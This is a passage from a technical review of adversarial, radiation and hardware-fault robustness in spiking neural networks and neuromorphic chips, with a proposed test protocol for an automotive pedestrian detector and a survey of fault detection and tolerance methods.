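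In the same experiments, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain AT kept 41.9 per cent accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, but only 32.7 per cent under Square, a "black-box" attack that uses only the network's outputs and no gradient. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so the PGD gradient must have been poor.

In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to keep membrane potentials away from the firing threshold, where a small change can flip a spike, and added noise to the neurons. Without adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network kept 51.4 per cent accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack but only 0.45 per cent after 40 steps of PGD, so the one-step result alone would have made it look fairly robust. Combining the defence with RAT raised the 40-step figure to 33.1 per cent,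 with 87.3 per cent clean accuracy.

### Comparison with conventional networks

Schmolli and colleagues offer the closest comparison. They trained a conventional network to resist attacks, removed 90 per cent of its weights, converted it to a spiking network and trained it further. The Square attack works the same way on both networks. The white-box comparison is less equal because the attacks on the spiking network used all 19 surrogate gradients, while those on the conventional network needed none.

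| CIFAR-10 test | Spiking | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| APGD, 2/255 | 62.6% | 79.5% |
| APGD, 4/255 | 47.9% | 57.9% |
| APGD, 8/255 | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| Square, 8/255, 500 queries | 52.3% | 61.1% |
| Square, 8/255, 1,000 queries | 46.5% | 51.6% |
| Square, 8/255, 5,000 queries | 36.3% | 32.7% |

The conventional network did better in most of these tests, and the spiking network led only under the heaviest attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, sparse versions of the two had almost the same clean accuracy (53.7 per cent spiking, 54.4 conventional), but under PGD at 4/255 the spiking network's accuracy fell to 9.2 per cent and the conventional network's to 20.1. These results do not support a general claim that spiking networks resist attacks better. Spiking networks may suit small devices, since one that kept only 1 per cent of its weights had 85.2 per cent clean accuracy on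 CIFAR-10 and 22.9 per cent under PGD at 8/255.

### How a detector fails

Classification accuracy does not show how an object detector behaves under attack. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) ran 10 steps of PGD at 8/255 against four spiking detectors. Three lost most of their detections. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept 71 per cent of its detections, but nearly all were wrong, and its average precision fell from 0.528 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that only counts detections would reveal little of this failure. With such a detector, the example car could miss the pedestrian and brake for an empty patch of road.

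Kang and Baek suggest that this failure may be linked to the features that make EMS-YOLO suitable for neuromorphic chips, though they acknowledge that one model cannot establish the link. The attack may have been too weak, because a 100-step APGD attack removed 89 per cent of the detections. They reject faulty gradients as the explanation, partly because images altered to fool other detectors had almost no effect on EMS-YOLO. That result also means that this attack depended on knowing the network's weights.

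### Changes to event streams

Limiting an attack by pixel brightness makes little sense for an event camera. If the CIFAR10-DVS inputs are event counts, a limit of 8/255 lets each count change by about 0.03 of an event, which no camera can produce. The relatively high accuracies on that dataset are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks on real event streams. A realistic test adds, removes or moves whole events.

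*Time Is All It Takes* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the timing of spikes. It limits how far each spike may move, the total delay and the number of spikes that move, and it never puts two spikes in the same place. Spike counts stay the same, so a check on event rates would not detect the attack. Current defences performed poorly against it in experiments that included networks trained specifically to resist changes in timing.

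The effect of an attack can also depend on the interval over which software groups events into time steps. *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on the raw events before this grouping. Shifting an event by half a millisecond may leave it in the same ten-millisecond step but move it into the next one-millisecond step. If the maker changes the interval, it has to repeat the attack tests.

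An attacker's access determines how they can change the input. Someone at the roadside can add events with a flashing light, but would probably need access to the cable or the camera's software to move individual events by a chosen amount. The test limits should be based on an analysis of the access an attacker could have.

### Tampering with the device

*Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on the training process and the hardware as well as the input. In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters the training so that the network behaves normally until a secret trigger appears. For an event camera, the trigger could be a light blinking in a certain rhythm, which ordinary accuracy tests would almost never contain.

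Side-channel attacks infer secrets from a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. Event-driven chips may be particularly vulnerable because their power use follows their spikes. An attacker could use stolen weights to carry out the white-box attacks described above, although the leak itself does not make a car brake.

An attacker can also induce faults, for example with a laser or by disturbing the supply voltage. Unlike accidental faults, these can be timed to cause the most harm and to hit a car's main and fallback detectors together. Hardware Trojans are malicious circuits that someone hides in a chip during its design or manufacture, and they may stay inactive throughout testing.

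In their survey, Sorrentino and colleagues separate attacks shown in simulation from those shown on programmable chips, on custom chips or by physical measurement. An assessor should do the same, because noise in a real device may hide a leak seen in simulation, and the simulation may omit other ways the device leaks. All the numerical attack results cited above come from software, not neuromorphic chips. Sorrentino and colleagues also note that device studies often report robustness without stating what the attacker knows or can access. A claim of tamper resistance can't be tested without that information.

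### A minimum test protocol

For the example car, the maker could use the following protocol. The limits and pass marks are illustrative.

| | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| T1: natural disturbance | 3,000 approaches each with rain, lamp flicker, scattered faulty pixels and clustered faulty pixels | R1 holds in every approach, or the fallback takes over within 100 ms |
| T2: validity of the attacks | Repeat the T3 attacks with twice the steps, with much larger changes and with a gradient-free attack | Doubling the steps lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point; very large changes reduce it to almost zero; the gradient-free attack is no stronger |
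| T3: worst-case events | Add, remove and move events in 300 pedestrian clips and 300 clear-road clips, within the limits of the access analysis; use several surrogates, one of them adaptive, and at least 1,000 steps | No attack causes a late detection or a false braking command |
| T4: hidden triggers | Search for one small pattern of events that changes the result in many clips | No pattern within the T3 limits changes more than 1% of 3,000 new clips |
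| T5: real hardware | Replay the most harmful inputs from T3 and T4 on the chip, and stage those that a roadside light can produce in front of the camera | Same as T3 |
| T6: tampering | 300 attempts each to load altered weights, use the debugging port and disturb the supply voltage | The chip blocks the attempt, or the fallback takes over within 100 ms |

T2 comes before T3 because a network can pass T3 if the attack is weak. If T2 fails, the maker has to improve the attack before T3 counts as evidence. For chips or networks with random noise, the attack should average its gradient over at least ten runs per step, and the maker should repeat each T5 clip 300 times.

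A pass in T3 supports the claim that these attacks succeed on fewer than 1 per cent of similar clips. If the access analysis showed that an attacker could make changes as harmful as changes of 8/255 are for photographs, a detector no more robust than the networks above would fail the test. The maker would then have to reduce the attacker's access, for example by authenticating the data from the camera, or require a second sensor to confirm the reading.

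## Measuring what hardware faults do

Hardware faults can arise by accident as well as from attacks. Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that strikes a chip can flip a stored bit. Circuits also wear out or leave the factory with defects. To estimate the danger, engineers need to know how often each fault occurs and how often it leads to a harmful output. Beam tests, which expose a running chip to far more particles than it would receive in normal use, mainly measure how often faults occur, while fault injection mainly measures how often they lead to harmful outputs.

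### Fault models

*SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024) presents an open-source fault injector for spiking networks. The tool describes a fault by its effect on a neuron or weight, whatever the physical cause. A fault can be permanent or last only a few time steps. The first six rows of the table correspond to SpikeFI's built-in fault models, and users can add others, such as those in the last two rows.

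| Fault | Effect | How to simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead neuron | Never fires | Set its output to 0 at every step |
| Saturated neuron | Fires at every step, even without input | Set its output to 1 at every step |
| Mistimed neuron | Responds or recovers too quickly or too slowly | Multiply its time constant by a factor ρ |
| Shifted threshold | Fires too easily or too rarely | Multiply θ by ρ |
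| Stuck weight | Stays at 0 or at an extreme value | Replace the weight |
| Flipped weight | One stored bit changes | Q⁻¹(Q(w) ⊕ 2ᵇ) |
| Lost spike | Never reaches some of its destinations | Delete it from those neurons' input |
| Memristor drift | Many weights change gradually | Multiply each weight by a factor that changes over time |

In the formula, Q converts the weight to the stored integer, ⊕ 2ᵇ flips bit *b*, and Q⁻¹ converts the result back to a weight. Suppose a chip stores the weight of 0.40 from the first worked example as the 8-bit signed integer 40. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.41, which has little effect. Flipping the bit worth 64 gives 1.04, so a single spike from input B now makes the neuron fire. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.88, so spikes from B now inhibit the neuron.

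Drift needs a different test because it affects many memory cells at once. If both weights in that example shrink by 10 per cent, the potential at step 4 is 0.950 instead of 1.056 and the neuron never fires. An engineer who changed one weight at a time could miss this.

Radiation can also alter memristors without flipping a bit. In *Training a Neural Network on Analog TaOx ReRAM Devices*, Jacobs-Gedrim, Hughart and colleagues (2019) bombarded tantalum oxide memory cells with silicon ions and evaluated how a network using the cells as weights would classify images. The results were consistent with the ions knocking oxygen atoms out of place.

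Spyrou and colleagues assume that neurons and synapses fail independently. This assumption does not hold on a time-multiplexed chip, where neurons share circuits. To simulate a permanent fault in a shared circuit, the engineer has to inject the fault into every neuron that the circuit updates.

### Injecting faults in simulation

Spyrou and colleagues tested two networks that take event-camera input. One recognised handwritten digits with 97.8 per cent accuracy, and the other recognised 11 hand and arm gestures with 86.4 per cent. They injected one fault at a time and reran the test recordings. All 189,956 injections took about three and a half days.

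SpikeFI saves time by reusing the fault-free results for every layer before the fault. It can also stop early if a fault leaves its layer's output unchanged. Users can let it stop when the output differs by a small number of spikes, but even a tolerance of one spike caused it to label some critical faults harmless, so the tolerance should be zero in safety work.

Saturated neurons did far more harm than dead ones. A dead output neuron lowered the digit network's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, because it could no longer recognise one of the ten digits. A saturated output neuron made the network choose the same digit every time, which left accuracy at about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. No dead or saturated neuron in the first two layers made a difference, and only 2 per cent of neurons in the third layer were critical.

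Errors in a neuron's timing or threshold had a noticeable effect only in the output layer. There, the digit network kept its accuracy until the threshold or the membrane time constant fell to about 40 per cent of its normal value. The gesture network lost accuracy after much smaller changes.

Spyrou and colleagues tested weight faults in every connection between the last hidden layer and the output. Flips in the higher bits did the most damage, though in the digit network even flips in the lowest bit were critical for many connections. A weight stuck at a large positive value was worse than one stuck at a large negative value, because it can make an output neuron fire constantly, while a large negative weight can only silence the neuron.

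These results rank faults by how much they reduce accuracy, but the ISO 26262 calculation requires their effects on missed braking and false braking separately. A saturated "pedestrian" neuron in the detector makes every reading positive, so the car brakes without cause within 60 milliseconds, while a dead one means the car never brakes for pedestrians.

A network can also learn to compensate for faults that exist before training. The digit network reached its full accuracy with up to 100 faults outside the output layer. This could make chips with known manufacturing defects usable, but a fault that appears in service would require taking the network offline and retraining it.

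### A spiking processor in a neutron beam

Simulation cannot show how often neutrons flip bits in a real chip. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) measured this for ODIN, an open-source digital processor with 256 neurons and on-chip learning. They loaded the design onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with configurable circuits, and chose a type that keeps its configuration in flash memory, which resists radiation. They also triplicated the communication and control circuits around ODIN so that most failures would come from ODIN itself.

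ODIN had to recognise handwritten digits of 16 × 16 pixels, with one output neuron for each digit. Nijsink's earlier thesis on the same experiment, *Improving Radiation Tolerance for Neuromorphic Processors* (2025), reports that rounding the weights to three bits had already cut accuracy from 92.5 to 82.5 per cent.

The team placed the board in the beam at ChipIR, a neutron source at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England.

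| Weights | Images per run | Runs | Time in beam | Neutrons per cm² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6,000 | 21 | 7 h 10 min | 1.18 × 10¹¹ | Stable |
| Learning | 6,000 | 21 | 7 h 10 min | 1.14 × 10¹¹ | Stable |
| Learning | 60,000 | 6 | 27 h 37 min | 4.03 × 10¹¹ | Collapsed in two runs |

To count upsets, the team compared the weight memory before and after each run. Learning changes weights too, so they counted only the runs with fixed weights and found 492 flipped bits. Dividing by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the cross-section, which is the size of target that the memory in effect presents to the beam:

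σ = 492 / (1.18 × 10¹¹) = 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm²

A count of 492 flips has a margin of error of about 9 per cent from chance alone, at 95 per cent confidence. Nijsink gives 4.32 × 10⁻⁹ cm², based on the same 492 flips and a slightly lower neutron count, and the difference is well within that margin.

The stable accuracy in the short runs is weaker evidence of fault tolerance than it seems. The network used only ten of ODIN's neurons, whose weights took up 10,240 of the 262,144 bits, or 3.9 per cent. According to Nijsink, an average of 29 bits flipped in each short run with fixed weights, but only 0.5 bits per run flipped in the part in use, so roughly half of those runs left the network's weights undamaged.

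### From cross-section to failures in time

The upset rate in FIT is the cross-section multiplied by the neutron flux per hour and by 10⁹. Engineers commonly assume a flux of about 13 neutrons per cm² per hour at sea level and about 6,000 at an airliner's cruising altitude. Nijsink describes the beam as delivering 5 million neutrons per cm² per second, about a billion times the natural rate. This implies a natural rate of about 18 neutrons per cm² per hour, which roughly agrees with the sea-level value.

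| Place | Neutrons per cm² per hour | All weight bits | Bits in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 13 | 54 FIT | 2.1 FIT |
| Cruising altitude | 6,000 | 25,000 FIT | 980 FIT |

These figures are rates of flipped bits, and most flips may do no harm. They are also low because ODIN is tiny. Suppose the detector in the braking example has 10 million weights of 8 bits each, stored in memory as sensitive as ODIN's. Its 80 million bits would together flip at about 16,500 FIT at sea level. The assumed rate of dangerous failures in that example was 300 FIT before any checks. For that assumption to hold, no more than 1.8 per cent of the flips could be dangerous, even if nothing else on the chip ever failed.

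The maker can measure that share by fault injection. If 3,000 randomly chosen flips produce no dangerous result, the share is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and dangerous flips occur at less than 17 FIT. Up to 80,000 bits could still be dangerous, so the test would support a claim about the failure rate but not the stricter claim that no single flipped bit can cause harm.

The maker also has to consider how many flips can accumulate before the chip reloads its weights. In a car that runs for 400 hours a year and reloads the weights at each start, the detector would have one flip in about 150 years. At cruising altitude, the same detector would have one about every 130 hours, and several would soon accumulate in an aircraft that never reloaded the weights.

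The cross-section has to be measured on the actual chip because sensitivity varies with the memory technology. The calculation leaves out neuron states, routing tables and logic, which need their own measurements.

### Does learning repair the damage?

Nijsink and colleagues suggest that on-chip learning could replace triplicated weight memory. A weight changed by a neutron would drift back towards a useful value as the network kept learning. Their evidence is a simulation in which they flipped bits at the measured rate and ran a round of learning after each period.

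Learning made little difference when the periods were equivalent to 20 or 40 hours in the beam. The researchers then ran 45 simulations with seven periods of 120 hours each, for a total of 840 hours. By the end, about 27 per cent of the bits in use had changed in the version without learning.

| After 840 simulated hours | Fixed weights | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 10.1% | 14.9% |
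| Average accuracy | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| Highest accuracy | 50.7% | 52.6% |

In the first period, learning changed the weights too much in response to the bit flips, and accuracy fell faster than with fixed weights. After 240 hours in the beam, equivalent to about 80,000 years of continuous flight at cruising altitude, both versions averaged below 50 per cent accuracy, too low to be useful. Only later did the learning version become more accurate than the fixed one.

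Nijsink argues that the effect could matter sooner in a larger system. He estimates that a network for full high-definition images, with 8,100 times as many inputs, would fail completely within seven years in space if it did not learn. This estimate holds only if a large network fails after the same number of flips as a small one. The larger network would also have 8,100 times as many weights, so the share of damaged weights would grow no faster than in the small network.

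In the thesis, learning extended the time to complete failure by at least 75 per cent. Some fixed-weight runs first fell to the level of guessing at 480 hours, while no learning run had done so by 840 hours. The thesis states the increase as at least 175 per cent, but that figure is the ratio of the two times.

The beam results do not show a benefit from learning. In the short runs, accuracy averaged 82.3 per cent with learning and 83.0 per cent without, almost the same gap as with the beam off. Nijsink also changed the learning settings between the beam test and the simulation, after finding by trial and error that other values gave higher accuracy. The version that did better in simulation was therefore never tested in the neutron beam.

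The two collapses, both in long runs with learning switched on, are more worrying. The worst run ended about 31 percentage points below the average of 75.8 per cent. Simulations of the same length never produced such sudden drops, so Nijsink and colleagues suspect faults outside the weight memory. A neutron might have changed a setting that controls every neuron's threshold. Because the results can differ in this way, engineers should run both kinds of test on the same design, as Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues did in *Trikarenos* (2024) for a conventional fault-tolerant chip.

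Nobody knows whether learning caused the collapses, made them worse or had no effect, because the team had no beam time left for long runs with fixed weights. The short runs cannot answer the question, because if collapses occur twice in 27.6 hours on average, a test of just over seven hours would record none about 60 per cent of the time. In a NASA presentation, *Radiation and Fault Tolerance for Neuromorphic Computing*, Alena (2022) warns that weights may be most vulnerable while a chip is learning them.

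The collapses also allow a rough estimate of how often the whole application fails. Two collapses in 4.03 × 10¹¹ neutrons per cm² give a cross-section of 5 × 10⁻¹² cm², or about 30 FIT at cruising altitude. With only two events, the true value could be from 4 to 110 FIT. Even 4 FIT exceeds the 1 FIT allowed for a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft, although ODIN is a tiny processor and the team had protected its surrounding control circuits.

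Learning does take up less memory than triplication, in which the chip stores three copies of each bit and takes a majority vote.

| Design | Lookup tables (logic) | Flip-flops | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN without learning | 62,000 | 53,000 | 36 KB |
| With learning | 75,000 | 59,000 | 36 KB |
| With triplicated memory | 65,000 | 53,000 | 108 KB |

Memory usually takes up most of a neuromorphic chip's area, so tripling it makes the chip much larger. But triplicated memory gives the correct weight immediately after a bit flip, whereas learning may restore some accuracy later. Nijsink concludes that learning cannot yet replace error correction because it does not maintain the original accuracy. His conclusion fits the data better than the more hopeful suggestion in the later paper.

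### Other chips and sensors under radiation

*The Impact of Proton-Induced Single Events on Image Classification* reports that a proton beam caused many errors inside IBM's TrueNorth chip and changed the balance between false positives and false negatives, but did not change the chip's overall accuracy.

For a safety function, that shift can matter more than the accuracy. Suppose a detector sees 1,000 scenes with a pedestrian and 1,000 without, and it misses 50 pedestrians and raises 50 false alarms. If radiation changes this to 90 missed pedestrians and 10 false alarms, the accuracy is still 95 per cent, but the detector misses almost twice as many pedestrians. An assessor should therefore ask for both error rates before and after irradiation.

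*Analog In-Memory Multiply-and-Accumulate Engine Fabricated in 22nm FDSOI Technology* (Moran, 2022) also reports a negligible loss of accuracy on TrueNorth, but documents a system crash after irradiation. Intel's Loihi fared worse in a proton test that Nijsink describes. It froze and suffered latch-up, a short circuit that a particle triggers and that usually lasts until someone turns off the power. Latch-up can destroy the chip if the current flows for too long. A list of faults limited to dead neurons and flipped weights leaves out both freezing and latch-up.

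In the neutron test of event cameras by Roffe and colleagues, neutrons seemed to act on the light-sensitive diodes rather than on stored bits. A strike caused a burst of "brighter" events for less than a millisecond, followed by about 10 milliseconds of "darker" events. Most strikes affected a cluster of fewer than ten pixels, but some produced lines up to 300 pixels long. One line produced 2,031 events in 0.8 milliseconds, slightly more than the braking example's rate limiter lets through from a whole region in one time step.

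The camera recovered quickly, and events from a swinging pendulum outnumbered the noise by 3.4 to 1 even in the intense beam. Roffe and colleagues also calculated the pendulum's direction of movement with the beam on and off. They concluded that radiation did not affect the calculation because the two results had a correlation of 0.72, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. That conclusion needs a comparison with two recordings made without the beam.

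In *Radiation-Induced Noise Resilience of Neuromorphic Architectures*, Roffe, Akolkar and colleagues later tested the software that interprets such events. They ran an event-based digit recogniser on ordinary processor boards in a neutron beam for about four days. Neutrons corrupted some intermediate values, but none of these errors reduced the recogniser's accuracy. The analysis left out crashes because they depend on the operating system, though they would count as failures in a safety function.

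The same recogniser was much more fragile in simulation. Five radiation bursts a second in the camera data lowered its accuracy, and about 80 a second reduced it to chance level. Accuracy also fell below 25 per cent when bits were flipped in the constant that sets how fast old events fade, even though the flips affected only a tenth of events. The constant affects every value in a feature, so an error in it spreads to all of them.

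### How far natural fault tolerance goes

Spiking networks tolerate many scattered faults. Most hidden neurons in the digit network could fail one at a time without consequence, and TrueNorth kept classifying images despite many internal errors. The networks do not tolerate faults in a single element that affects the whole result, such as an output neuron, a high-order bit near the output or a shared setting. Tolerance of scattered faults also does not protect against a chip that freezes.

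This tolerance may not come from resembling a brain. Nijsink attributes ODIN's stability to its unused memory, to three-bit weights that limit how far a bit flip can move a value, and to a single layer in which errors cannot spread. A small conventional network could have all three. None of these experiments compared a spiking and a conventional network on the same hardware, with the same weight precision and the same faults, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of spikes.

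A maker can still count measured fault tolerance in its ISO 26262 calculation. If fault injection shows that 99 per cent of weight flips cause neither missed nor false braking, the maker can classify that share as safe faults, but only for that trained network. It can then reserve chip area for circuits that guard against the remaining 1 per cent of flips and protect the shared settings and control logic.

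## Detecting and tolerating hardware faults

Manufacturers can reject defective chips at the factory, and later tests can find faults when a car starts or while it is on the road. Manufacturers can also design chips so that faults do no harm, or work around the damage. All of these methods require chip area, time or energy, and most published ones protect neurons and weights better than the routing between them.

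### Testing at the factory and at start-up

Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* that a factory test has to finish within a few seconds per chip. Running a trained network on its whole test set would take too long. It would also leave unused parts of the chip untested, so a customer who loads a different network could encounter a defect the factory missed.

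Test designers therefore look for a few inputs that reveal many faults. They inject one fault at a time in simulation and keep an input if the faulty network's answer differs from the healthy one's. As with the stored clips in R7, the best inputs are ones the healthy network only just gets right. *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits* ranks samples by the difference in spike count between the two most active output neurons. If the neuron for "3" fires 31 times and the one for "8" fires 30 times, a fault that removes two spikes from the first changes the answer. About ten such samples detected nearly all the faults that affect accuracy.

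If no recorded sample is close enough to the network's decision boundary, a designer can alter one slightly, as an attacker would. Other methods load several different networks to exercise more of the chip. Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues report that these approaches need tens to hundreds of tests, each as long as a full inference. Repeated fault simulations also become very slow for large networks.

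Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2024), in *Minimum Time Maximum Fault Coverage Testing of Spiking Neural Networks*, avoid those simulations by training the input. Their algorithm adjusts the input until it activates the neurons and a change in their spikes is likely to reach the output. The method cut the time to create a test from days to hours and the time to run it from minutes to seconds, with near-perfect fault coverage. The input is only as long as a few ordinary samples, so a chip could store it and replay it every time it starts.

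*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) reports slightly lower average coverage, 94.2 per cent, for a conventional accelerator, using four test inputs combined with the network's own weights. The figure covers faults in individual logic gates, a more detailed list than the faulty neurons and weights usually counted in tests for spiking chips, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

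Analogue neurons can have their own test circuit. In *Self-Testing Analog Spiking Neuron Circuit*, El-Sayed, Camuñas-Mesa and colleagues added a ramp generator and a small digital block to a neuron circuit. The ramp sweeps the neuron's bias voltages, which should make a healthy neuron produce each of its firing patterns, and the digital block reports any that are missing.

Testing every neuron separately would take a lot of circuitry. *Efficient Built-In Self-Test Strategy for Neuromorphic Hardware Based On Alarm Placement* (Mustafazade, Das and Kandasamy, 2024) proposes monitoring only a few, because a fault's effects spread along several paths. The method compares their spikes with the expected ones, using the smallest set of neurons that can still identify the faulty neuron.

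### Dangerous faults that leave accuracy unchanged

Many test generators target only faults that lower accuracy on the test set. If a fault only shifted the balance between misses and false alarms, as radiation did in TrueNorth, they would classify it as harmless and leave it untested. A fault that harms only a small group is also easy to overlook. Suppose five of 10,000 test clips show a pedestrian in a wheelchair, and the healthy detector gets all five right. A fault that makes it miss all five lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. The maker should therefore count misses and false alarms separately for each group of road users.

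A fault may do no harm until a second one occurs. If three copies of an output neuron vote on the answer, one dead copy does not affect the result, but two dead copies outvote the healthy one. A defect in an unused core can also become dangerous when a software update moves neurons there. The start-up test should therefore report such faults even if the current network gives the right answers.

### Checks during operation

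Saturated neurons, which do the most damage, are among the easiest to detect because they fire without input. *Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks* (Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving each neuron a three-bit counter that counts output spikes and resets to zero whenever an input spike arrives. A healthy neuron needs several input spikes to fire once, so its counter stays low, but a saturated neuron keeps firing, and its counter overflows at the eighth spike.

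This check works if the neuron can fire many times between inputs, as the analogue neuron in the simulation could. On a chip that runs in time steps, a neuron fires at most once per step. If it has 100 inputs that each spike independently in 5 per cent of steps, only 0.6 per cent of steps bring no input. Eight such steps in a row would practically never occur, so the counter would fail to detect a saturated neuron. A maker could still use the check at start-up, with the input switched off.

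*SoftSNN* (Putra, Hanif and Shafique, 2022) checks the membrane potential instead. If it stays at or above the threshold for two clock cycles, the reset has failed and the circuit blocks the neuron's spikes. This check depends on the reset rule but not on the input. On a chip that subtracts the threshold after a spike, a healthy neuron with a threshold of 1 that reaches 2.4 keeps 1.4 and would fail the check.

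A monitor needs an expected spike count to detect missing spikes. In *Online Performance Monitoring of Neuromorphic Computing Systems*, Mishra, Das and Kandasamy trained small software models to predict the average interval between a neuron's output spikes from the rates and intervals of its inputs. The monitor raises an alarm when the measured interval differs too much from the prediction. They simulated grids of memory cells and either set one weight to zero, which removes or delays spikes, or tripled it, which adds spikes.

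| Grid | Missing spikes, 10% of cells in use | Missing spikes, 50% in use | Extra spikes, 10% in use | Extra spikes, 50% in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 92% detected | 72% | 94% | 84% |
| 64 × 64 | 89% | 70% | 89% | 69% |
| 128 × 128 | 71% | 16% | 83% | 30% |

Detection gets worse as a neuron gains inputs because one wrong weight then has less effect on the average interval. The monitor also observes spikes for a full second before it decides, but the example car's fallback must take over within 100 milliseconds. Mishra and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, although a lower alarm threshold would produce more false alarms as well as detect more faults.

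In *Hierarchical Model-Based Approach for Concurrent Testing of Neuromorphic Architecture*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) present a successor method that monitors the whole system as well as individual neurons. They tested it on an open-source neuromorphic processor design with three image datasets and report high fault coverage with less computation.

Spike counts can also be used to predict whether a particular answer is correct. *On-Line Testing of Neuromorphic Hardware* describes two small classifiers that do this, built into an FPGA-based neuromorphic system. For most inputs, they produce a prediction without delay. If the prediction is uncertain, the system replays the input, which helps with transient faults because the same fault is unlikely to occur twice. In the braking example, replaying a 20-millisecond reading at normal speed would take another 20 milliseconds of the available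 time.

### Masking faults

Training with dropout can make a network more tolerant of dead neurons without adding chip area. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons in each training round, so the network learns not to rely on any single one. Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues found that after this training, a single dead neuron in a hidden layer no longer affected accuracy. Their digit-recognition network kept its full accuracy with up to 40 per cent of the last hidden layer dead. A gesture-recognition network stayed above 80 per cent accuracy with 20 per cent of that layer dead, compared with 87.9 per cent without faults.

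Dropout does not protect against saturated neurons and sometimes made their effect worse. The researchers therefore turn a saturated neuron into a dead one, which the network can tolerate. A single extra transistor can switch off their analogue neuron. Alternatively, the chip can set the neuron's outgoing weights to zero, but the neuron continues to use power.

Output neurons need more protection because each represents a whole class. Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues triplicate them and take a majority vote of their outputs. This adds little hardware, since output neurons make up 0.57 per cent of the neurons in the digit network and 0.04 per cent in the gesture network. On a time-multiplexed chip, however, the three copies have to run on different circuits, or a single fault could corrupt all three.

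*Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (2026) argues that engineers lose much of the benefit of brain-like hardware when they correct its noise, and that neural algorithms should tolerate modest noise by themselves. The dropout results support this only for scattered faults in hidden neurons.

SoftSNN also limits the damage from corrupted weights. As the chip reads each weight, a comparator checks whether it equals or exceeds the largest weight in the fault-free network. If it does, the chip replaces it with zero, that largest weight or a common weight value. Putra and colleagues simulated this on a 900-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits. With faults in 10 per cent of the stored bits and neuron operations, accuracy fell by less than 3 per cent. At that fault rate, about 57 per cent of the 8-bit weights contain at least one wrong bit.

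| Protection | Time per inference | Energy | Extra area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | – |
| SoftSNN, replacing with zero | under 1.06 | under 1.6 | 14% |
| SoftSNN, replacing with another value | under 1.06 | under 1.6 | 18% |
| Running the network three times and voting | about 3 | 3 | none |

The result may not hold for other networks. This network had 900 neurons for ten digits, so many neurons could recognise the same digit, while a pedestrian detector may have only a few output neurons. Its weights were also all positive, so an upper limit was enough.

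In the earlier example of a weight of 0.40 stored as the integer 40, with 0.50 as the largest healthy weight, SoftSNN would catch the flip that produces 1.04. It would miss the flip of the sign bit, which produces −0.88, unless the designer added a lower limit. It would also miss a flip of the bit worth 32, because the result, 0.08, is within any sensible limits. The published rule also replaces the largest healthy weight, so the designer should set the limit slightly above it.

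Error-correcting codes can restore the exact value. Rogenmoser and colleagues used one in Trikarenos, their conventional fault-tolerant chip. Every 32-bit word has seven extra bits, which let the chip correct one wrong bit and detect two. A circuit called a scrubber also continuously reads through the memory and corrects errors before a second one can occur in the same word. In a neutron beam, the chip corrected all 18,786 bit flips the team recorded.

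The extra memory this protection needs depends on how the designer groups the weights. Protecting each 8-bit weight separately takes five extra bits, or 63 per cent more memory. If eight weights share a 64-bit word, eight extra bits are enough, or 12.5 per cent. But a chip that learns must then read the whole word and recalculate its extra bits whenever it changes one weight.

Error-correcting codes protect stored data but not the circuits that process it. Trikarenos therefore runs the same program on three processor cores and votes on their outputs. During the neutron beam test, this corrected 13 errors, and the chip never crashed. The three cores could do almost three times as much work if they ran independently.

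### Working around permanent faults

Rewriting a weight does not help if the memory cell is permanently stuck. *ReSpawn* (Putra, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) instead stores the weight's least important bits in the faulty cells. The manufacturer first tests the memory and records which cells are faulty. The chip then rotates each weight's bits so that the most important ones are in the longest run of good cells, and rotates them back when it reads the weight.

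Suppose the cell that normally holds the bit worth 64 is stuck at 1. The stored integer 40 then reads as 104, so the weight becomes 1.04 instead of 0.40. Rotating the bits by two places puts the lowest bit in the stuck cell, so the weight reads as 0.41.

ReSpawn raised the accuracy of a 900-neuron network with faulty memory by up to 70 per cent compared with the same network without protection. It handles faults in both main memory and the small on-chip buffer. Buffer faults did more harm in the experiments because many weights pass through the same few cells.

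*RescueSNN* (Putra, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) extended the idea to the circuits that compute. Besides rearranging bits, it takes account of how each neuron circuit fails. The chip can usually keep using a neuron circuit that cannot leak or fire, but it has to avoid one that cannot reset, because that circuit fires continuously. With faults in half of all possible locations, accuracy was up to 80 per cent higher than without protection, and throughput fell by less than 25 per cent.

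Both improvements are measured against a badly damaged chip, so they do not show how much accuracy is still lost. Both methods also need an up-to-date list of faults. A list made at the factory omits cells that wear out later, and no one can list in advance the bits that neutrons will flip.

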